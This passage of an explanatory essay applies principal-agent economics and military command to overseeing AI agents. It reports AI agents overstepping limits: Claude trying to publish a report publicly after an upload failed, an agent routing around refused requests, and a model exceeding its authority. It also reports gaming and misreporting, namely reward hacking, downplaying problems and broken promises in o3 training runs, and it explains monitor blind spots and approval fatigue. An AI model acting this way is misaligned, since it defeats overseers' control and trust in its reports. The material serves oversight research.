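Models' written reasoning can become less useful to monitors, but this decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model for written reasoning that is informative about its output. This training improved monitoring of all three models whose reasoning had declined in this way, and also of models without that problem. The results are encouraging, but they come from research models. Developers of the most capable systems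 would need to show that the training also works on those systems without making them less useful.

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new, with limits that researchers do not yet understand well. An approver who cannot estimate q cannot work out how much auditing is enough.

### AI systems that monitor other AI systems

A full log may be far too long for a person to read. One advanced AI now typically monitors another, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The monitor reviews the agent's actions and written reasoning, and can stop the agent before it does harm.

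An AI monitor makes it practical to check everything, which raises p to 100%. Its effect on q depends on what it can recognize. Two monitors that each recognize 20% of bad details would together recognize 36% if their mistakes were independent. If both are copies of the same model, they may overlook the same details and together recognize little more than 20%. An approver therefore gains more from adding a monitor that works differently, such as a simple program that tries to open each record, than from adding another copy of the first.

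### Matching checks to the task

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind propose a general framework for delegating tasks to AI agents and to people. They distinguish between continuous monitoring, periodic monitoring and monitoring triggered by a specified event. The amount of oversight should depend on the task, including how serious a failure would be, how easily someone can verify the result and whether anyone can undo it.

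At one end of the range, a program can verify a proof, so the approver hardly needs to trust whoever produced it. Open-ended research is at the other end and requires either a highly trusted agent or expensive human review. Tomašev and colleagues also want stricter limits on irreversible actions, such as deleting a database, than on drafting an email. They note that monitoring an AI in some critical tasks may cost so much that using a human would be cheaper.

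Because AI agents work fast, the choice between continuous and periodic monitoring matters. If an agent moves 2,000 records an hour and the director checks every six hours, a fault that starts at a random moment will affect 6,000 records on average before the next check. Monitoring triggered by a specified event can respond at once, but, like a commander's list of critical information, it covers only what someone thought of in advance.

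In their framework, Tomašev and colleagues address this partly by asking agents to recognize when a permitted request is ambiguous enough to question, and then to challenge it or ask a human to verify it. They also suggest fixed checks when conditions are stable and human intervention as needed when they are uncertain. Both ideas resemble the Army's rule on exceptional information and, like that rule, depend on an agent that can tell when something is wrong and is willing to report it.

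The framework is a conceptual proposal meant to inform the design of technical protocols. Experiments will have to determine how many AI agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors, which is a central practical question. Research on human organisations suggests that this number will vary with the goal and the field, so a figure for software development might not apply to hospital records.

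An approver could measure part of this directly by planting known faults in the work and counting how many the reviewers find. If they find 4 of 20, the best estimate of q is 20%, and the audit condition would require auditing half of the work. But with so few faults, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. At 44%, auditing less than a quarter of the work would be enough, while at 6% even auditing all of it would not be. Planting more faults would narrow the range, but the estimate would still cover only the kinds of fault that somebody knew how to plant.

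## Who decides what the plan leaves open

Finding a bad choice helps an approver only if the approver can overrule it. The residual control right, which is the right to decide whatever a contract or plan leaves open, can influence behaviour even when its holder never uses it, because everyone takes it into account. But it has little effect if the holder doesn't know enough to use it or cannot enforce it.

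### What buying the coal mine changes

In the earlier example, a power plant built next to a coal mine was exposed to hold-up. Hart attributes this to the mine owner's right to decide which coal to dig when the contract doesn't specify it, which allows the owner to threaten to supply high-ash coal. In 1986, Grossman and Hart essentially defined the owner of an asset as whoever has the right to decide on uses the contract doesn't cover.

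If the power plant buys the mine in advance, it acquires the right to order the manager to dig low-ash coal and to replace a manager who refuses. It can then safely build next to the mine, which saves the cost of transporting coal.

The purchase can also weaken the manager's incentive to look for savings. Suppose the manager could find a way to dig that would save 5, but finding it would take time and effort worth 3. A manager who owns the mine keeps the whole saving and gains 2. After the purchase, the manager is an employee who needs the plant owner's permission to use the idea, and the owner can demand a share of the saving. If they split it equally, the manager gets 2.5 for an effort of 3 and has no reason to look. A contract cannot fix this if it cannot describe the search well enough to reward it. Control should therefore go to the side whose effort matters more, counting only effort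 that a contract cannot reward.

In 1990, Hart and Moore extended the theory to many assets and workers. They found that assets that depend on each other should have a single owner, and that indispensable people should own the assets they work with.

Even if nobody can replace an AI agent, the second finding is a weaker reason to give it control than to give control to a mine manager. The finding assumes that an agent will make an effort only if it gets a share of the gains, but a developer can train an AI to look for savings whether or not it keeps any of them.

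Residual control matters most when quality is hard to specify. Hart gives the example of a private prison company that hires cheaper, less well-trained guards without breaking its contract. In a 1997 paper with Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, he concluded that for maximum-security prisons, the danger of such cost cutting probably outweighs a private company's greater incentive to innovate, so the government should run them.

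Control can also shift with results. Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg found that venture capital contracts often give the investor more control if the company does badly. For example, the investor may gain a majority of votes if earnings fall below a stated level. The founder regains control as performance improves. An approver could similarly let an AI agent work freely until its error rate passes a limit, then require approval for every step. This works only if the approver can measure the errors and the agent cannot influence the measurement.

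Sometimes a third party also has a claim to control. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) model an AI agent that works inside a user's account on a digital platform. If the platform can block such agents at will, users and agent providers invest too little in them because they fear being excluded. If users alone decide, the provider has too little reason to prevent harm to the platform and other people. Zhang and Xu propose that platforms be required to admit agents that meet a verifiable standard but allowed to refuse others. Among other things, the standard would require that users can withdraw their permission. The simulations in the paper illustrate the model but do not estimate how large these effects would be in any real dispute.

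### Decisions that a commander keeps

In an army, the commander starts with the residual rights and delegates some of them to subordinates. The U.S. Army tells commanders to delegate according to their judgment of a subordinate's capabilities and experience, and to identify the decisions they cannot delegate.

A limit in the plan forbids an option, whereas a reserved decision leaves the option open but lets only the superior choose it. The hospital director in the earlier example might reserve the decision to delete the old records. The project manager could still recommend deletion, and the director could agree once the new system had proved reliable.

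When a commander reserves a decision, the work has to wait for the commander to make it. The Army delegates partly so that fewer decisions reach the top and subordinates can respond faster. A commander who reserved hundreds of decisions would lose both benefits and would probably have little time to think about each decision.

For other decisions, the Army's practice of reporting an action and proceeding unless stopped avoids this delay. Suppose subordinates report 100 actions, ten of them bad, and the commander reads 70% of the reports in time and judges those correctly. On average, three bad actions go ahead because the commander doesn't read the reports in time. If subordinates had to wait for permission, those three would not happen, but neither would 27 good ones. In this example, reporting and proceeding is better as long as a bad action does less than nine times as much harm as a good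 one does good.

### Formal and real authority

The commander in this example has the right to decide on all 100 actions but decides on only 70. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority." For instance, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but top executives may dominate the board. Those executives often accept whatever projects their divisions propose.

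In the model, an approver and an agent face several projects that look alike at first. Some are so bad that neither would pick a project at random. The approver has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the agent has probability e. Each can raise its probability by putting in more effort.

An informed approver chooses the project she likes best, which is worth B to her. An uninformed approver accepts the proposal of an informed agent. The agent proposes its own favourite, which is worth αB to the approver on average, where α is the congruence between them. In the simplest case, α is the probability that both prefer the same project. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The approver's expected payoff is therefore

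E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − the cost of her effort.

The agent's payoff has the same form. If b is the value to the agent of its own favourite, and β is the fraction of b it gets on average when the approver's favourite goes ahead, the agent expects

E × β × b + (1 − E) × e × b − the cost of its effort.

The approver could instead give the agent formal authority. An informed agent then chooses for itself, and the approver's knowledge matters only when the agent has none. Her payoff becomes

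e × α × B + (1 − e) × E × B − the cost of her effort.

When the approver keeps formal authority, the agent's proposal decides the outcome with probability (1 − E)e, and the probability that anything happens is E + (1 − E)e. The agent's share of the decisions is the first probability divided by the second. For given levels of knowledge, the approver gains E × e × (1 − α) × B by keeping formal authority. The last column of the table shows this gain for a congruence of 70%.

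| Approver informed (E) | Agent informed (e) | Share of decisions the agent makes | Gain from keeping formal authority, as a share of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 25% | 9% |
| 20% | 80% | 76% | 5% |
| 5% | 95% | 95% | 1% |

In the last row, the approver can overrule the agent on everything, but the agent makes 95% of the decisions. Her formal authority matters very little because it changes the outcome only when both are informed and disagree. More time or clearer information would help, but more rights would not.

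Aghion and Tirole also give a reason to hand over formal authority. An agent has less reason to investigate if it expects the approver to overrule it. If the congruence in the first row were 90%, the approver would get 0.78B by keeping formal authority and 0.75B by giving it up, before the cost of her effort. But if giving it up raised the agent's chance of being informed from 50% to 70% and left her own chance unchanged, she would get 0.81B. An AI agent may investigate just as thoroughly when it expects to be overruled, in which case this benefit disappears and the main reason to delegate is to save the approver's time.

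E can fall when an approver supervises too many agents, faces urgent decisions or shares her authority with other superiors. Fast AI agents can create the first two problems by producing many decisions and leaving little time for each. E can also fall when the approver gets involved late. For example, outside members of a thesis jury who wait for the finished thesis usually have to accept it.

The agent can also affect E by deciding how much to tell the approver. In the model, the agent gains from a better-informed approver only if β is greater than e, because it expects β × b when she chooses the project and e × b when she leaves the choice to the agent. An agent that is informed 95% of the time therefore wants her to understand only if her favourite project would give it more than 95% of what its own would. A more capable agent gains less by explaining. This applies to an AI only if the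 AI prefers some options for reasons of its own, but that is when the approver most needs a good explanation.

### When a bad proposal is worse than nothing

An uninformed approver in this model accepts the agent's proposal because even a project she would not have chosen is at least as good as no project. Aghion and Tirole note that their result depends on this assumption. They don't calculate what happens when a bad proposal does great harm, but the arithmetic is short. Suppose a good proposal yields 1 and a bad one loses 50. Accepting a proposal without examining it pays only if

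α − 50 × (1 − α) > 0,

which requires α to be greater than 50/51, or about 98%.

| Loss from a bad proposal, if a good one yields 1 | Congruence needed to accept unexamined proposals |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 50 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% |

A congruence of 90% is far too low for an approver to accept proposals she has not examined. If she is informed 60% of the time and the agent is informed 50% of the time, she gets 0.6 on average by refusing those proposals and loses 0.22 on average by accepting them.

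An approver also needs a long record to establish that congruence is high enough. To be 95% confident that it exceeds 98%, the approver would need to see about 150 similar proposals in a row without a bad one.

The approver has a better option than refusing everything. Aghion and Tirole point out that an uninformed approver can use her formal authority to demand information, and accept a proposal only after the agent has shown that it is not harmful. Suppose she requires a test that all good proposals and one in ten bad ones pass. If 90% of proposals are good, about 98.9% of those that pass are good, which is just enough. The hospital director could refuse any plan for moving the records until the agent has restored a sample from the backup in front of someone. She would not need to know which of the 1,024 versions is best, but she would need to be able to trust the test result.

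### Letting a better-informed agent decide

An approver who has time to decide may still do better by leaving the decision to the agent. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares delegating a decision to a better-informed agent with asking that agent for advice. Delegation is better as long as the agent's bias is not too large relative to the approver's uncertainty.

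A standard example shows why. Suppose the right length for a trial of the hospital's new system is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 weeks. The project manager knows the right length but always wants the trial to run one week longer than that, and the harm from a wrong length grows with the square of the error.

| Who decides | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| The director, by guessing five weeks | 8.3 |
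| The director, after asking the manager | 3.1 |
| The manager | 1 |

Asking does worse than delegating because the manager has a reason to exaggerate, and the director knows it. The most the manager can credibly tell the director is whether the right length is under or over three weeks. The director then chooses 1.5 or 6.5 weeks, without using the rest of what the manager knows.

Delegation beats a guess if the bias is less than about 2.9 weeks (a squared bias below 8.3). On a scale from 0 to 1, the limit is about 0.29, the square root of 1/12, because a guess of one half has an average squared error of 1/12.

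Dessein also finds that an approver who delegates but keeps a veto usually does worse than one who delegates outright, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This is probably because an agent who fears a veto proposes what the approver will accept instead of what it knows to be right. A later paper, *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*, qualifies the case for delegation, finding that for some degrees of bias, a minister does better to keep the decision and hear from a junior official through a senior one with the opposite bias.

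These results are less reassuring for an approver who does not know how biased the agent is. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the manager's bias is one week and a 10% chance that it is nine. The average bias is only 1.8 weeks, well under the limit, but the average squared error from delegating is 9, which is worse than guessing. An approver of an unfamiliar AI system faces a similar problem. The system's bias may be small on most tasks, but a small chance of a very large bias can outweigh the value of everything the system knows. Dessein's results also support keeping a veto when the conflict is that extreme.

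### How often people simply approve

Many AI agents ask for permission before they take certain actions, which gives the user formal authority over those actions. The user's real authority depends on whether they examine the requests.

The largest body of evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programmers. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of its requests to take a single action. Most of these requests are probably for safe, routine actions, so the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% when it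 appeared after 50 or more requests.

An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands it let through, so a human reviewer would have added very little to the check.

Anthropic published these figures to support its decision to make the automated check the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people with their own files at stake might be more careful. But other research also finds that users approve actions they should refuse. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested a design in which users wrote rules in advance for what an agent could do without asking. Under this design, agents took 148 actions that went beyond their task, and users had approved 133 of them when asked.

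Approval requests often leave out information the user needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents and files, and found weak review by users contributed to 105. In 80 cases, users had switched to approving everything automatically. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains.

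Approvers also have trouble learning from their own past approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A system that inferred what its user wants from past approvals could therefore gain more freedom just because the user was tired.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. Plans are less frequent and easier to read, and they arrive before any work is done. Some other agents, including Devin, already ask for approval of the plan instead of each step, as *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes.

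The high rejection rate suggests that people do exercise authority over abstract plans. It is weaker evidence that they can prevent harm this way, because users reject a plan when they see something in it they dislike, and the hospital's ten bad versions all fit a plan that looks sensible.

The approver can also let the agent start work and interrupt it if something goes wrong. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation and give impeachment as an example, since a president can make decisions without prior approval but may lose office for them. Experienced users of Claude Code seem to be moving in this direction. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they approve fewer individual steps than new users but interrupt the agent more often. An approver who relies on interruption will let a bad choice stand whenever it does less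 harm than stopping the agent would, so making interruptions less harmful gives the approver more control.

Military researchers are concerned about the same loss of control. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, describe a hypothetical system that continually reassigns tasks as the status of units changes. The officer must review decisions as fast as the system produces them, and so has the least time for each when the fighting is most intense. If officers approve almost everything, the system is in effect making the decisions. Richard and colleagues advise recording how often officers reject the system's recommendations, and why.

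A low rejection rate can result from good proposals, inattentive officers, or both. Planted errors, like those in Anthropic's study, would help to distinguish these causes.

### Control over the options

A person who examines every proposal carefully can still lose control if the agent decides which proposals to make. *Atria Dawn* (2026) surveyed people who use AI in their projects. In 55% of decisions about method, the AI proposed options and a person selected one, which was the most common arrangement. People made the final choice in 85.5% of cases and the AI in 9.2%.

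*Atria Dawn* takes this as evidence that people who rely heavily on AI still make the final decisions. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, it shows that they keep formal authority, but not whether they knew enough to reject all the options or think of another. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, draws the opposite lesson from the same economic theory, arguing that a system that proposes the options and describes the trade-offs can acquire real authority even when a manager signs off on every decision.

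De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Towards Selection as Power*, call this selection power. An agent has this power if it controls which options exist, which of them the approver sees, and how it presents them. Even if every option on the list complies with every rule and the approver chooses freely among them, the agent can steer the result by leaving others out.

Suppose the hospital's agent shows the director three of the 1,014 acceptable versions of the plan. If it picks them at random, the director would on average rank the best of the three above about three-quarters of all the acceptable versions, so the director loses little by not seeing the rest. But if the agent prefers fast versions and the director prefers thorough ones, the agent can pick all three from the bottom of the director's ranking, and choosing the best of them then makes almost no difference.

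De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz propose letting the agent reason freely while a mechanism outside its control generates and narrows down the options. Taking no action is always a possible outcome. In their tests on financial decisions, this prevented the agent from dictating the result, although the choices still tended to concentrate on certain options. The tests assumed that the agent could not manipulate the person in charge. A simpler version is to ask a second person or a different system for options before looking at the agent's list.

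The company that built the AI also has some control over the options. Park compared versions of a language model before and after alignment training, in which a developer trains a model to follow chosen values. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation, even when circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. A business that uses such a model delegates decisions within limits that the developer has set and that the business may not be able to see or renegotiate. Those limits can also protect the business, since the same training that makes a model rigid helps prevent harmful recommendations.

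### What makes a right to stop effective

Even an attentive approver needs a way to enforce a refusal. The owner of the coal mine can dismiss its manager because a court would uphold the dismissal. The U.S. Army distinguishes commanders from other leaders and managers partly by their legal power to enforce orders. It adds that this power is rarely enough by itself, and that the best commanders also have personal authority, which comes from experience, character and example.

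A court can order the company that runs an AI system to act, but it cannot order the system itself. The approver must therefore rely on technical control over the system or on the system's willingness to stop. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that written limits work only when procedures and technical controls enforce them, because a system may have access to more than it is allowed to use.

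Most permission requests also give the approver a narrower right than an owner has. The owner of a mine may decide on every use that the contract does not mention, but a user who refuses a request blocks only that action. The agent decides what to try next, so in practice it holds the residual right. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, saw the agent continue by another route, and could not tell whether it was still respecting the limit. In an incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but the automated check blocked the attempt. An approver who wants to rule out a result has to say so, and the technical controls have to cover every route to it.

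The Off-Switch Game, a 2017 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, is about whether an AI would willingly let a person stop it. In the paper's model, a robot's goal is to satisfy a human's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. It is considering an action and can take it immediately, switch itself off, or wait for the human to either allow the action or switch the robot off.

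Suppose the robot assigns a 60% chance to the action being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance to it being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human always judges correctly, waiting for the human to decide is worth 6 on average, because the action happens only when it is good. The robot therefore has a reason of its own to let the human decide. It loses that reason if it assigns a 100% chance to the action being good, because waiting then gains nothing.

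The robot's incentive to wait can also disappear if the human makes mistakes. If the human judges wrongly with probability m, waiting is worth 6 − 10m, so the robot should wait only if m is below 40%. A robot that is 95% sure of its action should wait only if m is below 5%. In this example, the robot defers only to a human who is wrong less often than the robot expects to be. A more capable robot will therefore defer less often to the same human, and an overconfident one will defer too little.

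Routine approval further weakens the robot's reason to wait. Suppose the human stops only 13.6% of bad actions, as the testers in Anthropic's study did. A robot that is 95% sure its action is good then gains by waiting only if the human wrongly refuses fewer than about 0.7% of good actions. Above that rate, a robot designed only to serve the human's preferences would estimate that it serves them better by acting without asking.

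A robot whose aims differ from the human's has no such reason to wait, however unsure it is about what the human wants. It might still wait if it expected a penalty for acting or could not prevent the human from stopping it. The hospital could meet the second condition by letting someone use a system the agent cannot reach to cut off its access to the records.

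## Rewards, punishment and reputation

An agent whose aims differ from the approver's may still behave well if it expects to lose by behaving badly. Armies and businesses rely on this even where they speak mainly of trust. A subordinate who reports a mistake, or a supplier who renegotiates fairly, may act out of loyalty, but the subordinate's career or the supplier's next contract usually also depends on such conduct.

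### What officers and contractors stand to lose

An army shapes its officers' motives long before it needs to punish them, by selecting and training candidates and promoting those whom their superiors rate highly. In the United States, officers passed over twice for promotion usually have to leave, while those who serve 20 years earn a pension. American officers typically take command of a battalion after more than 15 years of service, when a serious breach of trust would put their career and pension at risk.

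A superior who loses confidence in a commander can relieve them of command without proving a crime. An American court-martial can punish more harshly, but it must first establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt of an offence such as disobeying a lawful order, neglecting a duty or making a false official statement. Relief from command can therefore rest on conduct that the superior has observed but that nobody could verify in court.

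Armies also have to punish selectively, because fear of blame discourages initiative. Superiors should respond severely to dishonesty and mildly to honest misjudgment, so they have to be able to tell the two apart.

A buyer can't demote a contractor, but it can withhold payment, sue or place the next order elsewhere. Construction clients often hold back 5% or 10% of the price until the builder has fixed any defects. A lawsuit may recover more, but only for failures that a judge can recognize. The threat of losing future business gives the contractor a reason to get right many of the details that courts miss, because a buyer can switch contractors without proving anything.

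### How much the future must count

Suppose a supplier can gain 10 once by betraying a buyer, perhaps by using cheap parts in a large order, while honest dealing is worth 2 to it in every period. If the buyer never deals with a cheat again, betrayal costs the supplier 2 in every later period. Let w be the weight the supplier gives to the next period compared with the present one. The future business is then worth 2w + 2w² + 2w³ and so on, which adds up to 2w/(1 − w). The supplier stays honest if

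2w/(1 − w) ≥ 10,

which requires w to be at least 5/6, or about 0.83.

The weight a supplier gives the next period depends on the supplier's patience and on the chance that the relationship will continue. The table is for a patient supplier, whose weight would be 0.95 if the buyer were certain to stay.

| Chance of replacement each period | Weight on the next period | Value of future business | Does honesty pay? |
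|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 38 | Yes |
| 10% | 0.86 | 11.8 | Yes |
| 20% | 0.76 | 6.3 | No |
| 50% | 0.48 | 1.8 | No |

A supplier no longer gains by staying honest once its chance of being replaced exceeds about 12% per period. A buyer who threatens to switch at any moment in the hope of keeping the supplier alert can therefore make betrayal more attractive.

The required weight also rises if the buyer might not notice the betrayal, to 0.91 when the chance of noticing is 50%. This is the audit condition again, with lost business as the penalty. Reputation lowers the required weight. If three buyers each provide the same business and would all leave on hearing of the betrayal, a weight of 0.63 is enough.

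A known end date is a particular problem. In the last period the supplier has no future business to lose, so a sensible buyer won't trust it then. That means the supplier has no future business to lose by cheating in the period before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. A deposit of 10 that the supplier forfeits by cheating would solve this, because the supplier can still lose it in the last period. An officer's pension works a little like such a deposit.

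### When rewards draw effort from what nobody measures

Rewards and punishments can push behaviour in the wrong direction. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) studied agents who divide their effort between several tasks, some easier to measure than others. The more strongly an approver rewards the measured task, the more the agent gives up by working on anything else. When an important task is very hard to measure, a fixed wage can therefore work better than any bonus.

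Suppose the hospital's project manager has ten hours to divide between moving records and checking them, and the director can count only the records moved. Each activity produces value in proportion to the square root of the hours spent on it. Without a bonus, the manager takes equal pride in both and spends five hours on each. A bonus that doubles the manager's return from moving records shifts the split to eight hours of moving and two of checking. If the director values checking twice as much as moving, the value of the work falls from 6.7 to 5.7. The work would regain its original value only if the bonus also persuaded the manager to work 14 hours instead of ten.

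Commander's intent is vulnerable to this because the purpose of an order is usually harder to measure than its tasks. In the earlier example, anyone can record when the division takes the bridge. But whether the crossing served its purpose depends partly on other units, and reports of damage to the town may arrive weeks later. If promotion depends on how soon the division takes the bridge, its commander has a reason to shell the town, even though the intent was to spare it. American headquarters in Vietnam created a similar problem when they measured progress by the number of enemy dead and units inflated the counts.

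Armies avoid some of this trouble by paying officers according to rank and length of service rather than objectives taken. Promotion depends largely on a superior's overall judgment, which can include things that nobody measures. But this gives officers a reason to please whoever evaluates them.

Holmström and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work, giving one person the tasks that are easy to measure and another the rest. The director could pay one team for speed and give the checking to someone on a fixed salary. A fixed salary works only if the person will make an effort without a bonus, so an approver who cannot measure the work still depends on the agent's character.

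### Why these sanctions miss an AI agent

An AI agent has no pension and usually no next contract. A copy that runs for an afternoon may have no later period to care about, and its developer may replace the model within months. Even if a copy cared about its model's prospects as much as a patient supplier cares about its own, the expected replacement could reduce the weight it gives to later periods to below 0.83.

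When a military commander delegates authority to a human officer, that officer also becomes answerable for how he or she uses it. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, argues that tasks can pass down a chain of AI agents but answerability cannot. A commander can withdraw a failed agent from a mission, but the agent has "no career to end" and the law recognizes no guilty mind in it. Nichols, a cyber officer in the U.S. Air Force, concludes that the commander who fielded the agents bears the share of answerability that a human officer would have borne, including for orders that no human wrote.

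Assigning the burden to the commander makes someone answerable, but it doesn't give the agent a motive to behave well. Kolt (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about civilian law in *Governing AI Agents*. Profit sharing, bonuses and fines work through self-interest, which an AI may lack. Kolt cites the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who observe that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize". A developer might be able to build an AI that cares about its own money, but the philosopher Matthew Oliver points out that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to prevent.

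Kolt adds that incentives often address the wrong problem. A chief executive who enriches himself at the shareholders' expense has the wrong motive, whereas an AI customer service agent that misstates a company's policy may be unable to handle an unfamiliar question, which a bonus would not fix. This argument was stronger when AI agents were less capable. Incompetence is a poor explanation of why GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority more often than less capable models did.

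Legal duties have a similar weakness. A human agent owes the principal loyalty, so the principal need not list every disloyal act in advance. But people honor this duty largely because a court can penalize a breach. Kolt suggests that working out what loyalty requires of an AI is, on some level, the same task as aligning it. One of the more practical options is to presume that an AI agent is disloyal until it shows how its actions serve the user. This works even if the agent does not fear punishment, because the user can withhold approval, but the user must be able to check the agent's explanation.

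Courts and customers can still punish the company that developed the AI. The company has money and a reputation to lose, expects to stay in business and can retrain the model, so the repeated-dealing condition applies to it much as it does to any supplier. But customers cannot punish it for harm that they never notice or cannot trace to the model, and even a punished company can fix the model only if it knows how to train the fault away.

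### Training instead of pay

Training gives a developer a kind of influence that no employer has. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training process adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a program that runs tests or another AI model. A training reward changes what the model tends to do, and the developer need not keep rewarding the model once it is at work, whereas a speed bonus gives the hospital's manager a reason to hurry without changing the manager's tastes.

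If training gives a model good character, that character is stronger than any human incentive. The model would behave well even when it had no future business at stake or when nobody could catch it. A developer can also copy the trained model, whereas an army has to spend 15 years trying to form such a character in each officer.

The best evidence for this is *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI. They built a set of realistic conversations that tested 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about serious harm, and used it for 5% of a model's reinforcement learning. This model did better than one with the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 other alignment-related tests, and by an average of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. The improvement was statistically significant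 on 30 tests, and the model was significantly worse on three.

In a stricter comparison, Jagadeesh and colleagues limited the special 5% to conversations about health. The model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and cheating in code. The model trained on the full set also deteriorated less when the researchers later trained it to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. By contrast, a bonus for honesty in one hospital department would hardly make its staff more honest elsewhere, or keep them honest after a new manager began to reward lying.

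Developers and users can also influence AI by keeping some versions and dropping others. This resembles repeat business but does not require the AI to care about its future. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) analyses this selection with a model from evolutionary theory, which favours the behaviour that makes a population of copies grow fastest in the long run. All copies are judged the same way at the same time, so having many of them gives no protection if they all act alike.

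This kind of selection does not always favour what people want. Suppose an assistant must decide whether to send a document, people reward sending it 70% of the time and withholding it otherwise, and any copy that chooses wrongly disappears. A population whose copies always send it will die out the first time people reward withholding it. The population that grows fastest in the long run sends it 70% of the time and withholds it otherwise. But its choices match what people want in only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases, compared with 70% for copies that always send it.

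### Learning to satisfy the grader

The case against relying on training rewards is that they reward whatever the grader scores, which may differ from what the developer wants. Suppose the two agree on 98% of training tasks. A model that follows the developer's intent and a model that follows the grader score equally well on those tasks, so training favours neither. On the other 2%, the model that follows the grader scores higher, so training favours it. Holmström and Milgrom's manager neglects unmeasured work while the bonus lasts, but a model may keep neglecting it even when nobody is grading.

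Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current AIs routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing a program that recognizes the test cases or downplaying problems in their work. Such behavior does not show that a model thinks about scores. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking, which is getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, from reward-seeking, which is reasoning about what will score well and acting on it. The boat that circled for points was reward hacking, though it had no concept of a grader. A model can also do what its designers want and still be reward-seeking, for example if it could cheat on a coding test but refrains because a grader would probably notice, much as an officer might tell the truth only for fear of a court-martial.

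Such a model looks identical to an honest one as long as the grader rewards honesty. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tell them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, wrote thousands of fictional articles, memos and transcripts and trained two copies of a model on different sets of them. The first copy learned that the grader rewarded completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The second learned the reverse. If the model follows the grader, the copies should behave differently, because each will do what it believes the grader rewards even though the leadership wants the opposite.

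The documents had to give the two authorities opposing wishes. In early trials that described only one authority's wishes, models often inferred that the others wanted the same thing, so a model that followed the grader might only have been trying to please its users. The documents also left out any description of how AI models behave, because a model might have imitated it. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model served.

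They then applied it to stages of a training run that aimed to improve the capability of OpenAI's o3 model and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it could not finish the task without the tool.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
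|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. An approver who tested both stages only under a grader that rewards honesty would have rated the late stage as more trustworthy because it broke fewer promises, even though its honesty depended much more on the grader.

Højmark and colleagues saw the same trend in harmless matters of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 programming tests, the model increasingly followed the grader over users or leadership as training went on, while its choices between the other authorities changed comparatively little. They also tested a model that others had trained to cheat for reward, which shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), their shorter account, reports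 a much smaller shift in another model whose training had instilled cheating less strongly.

These results concern unfinished versions of one model, o3, whose public version had safety training. The effect may also depend on the training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026) tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. So reinforcement learning does not always make a model reward-seeking, but it strengthened the tendency in at least one major developer's training.

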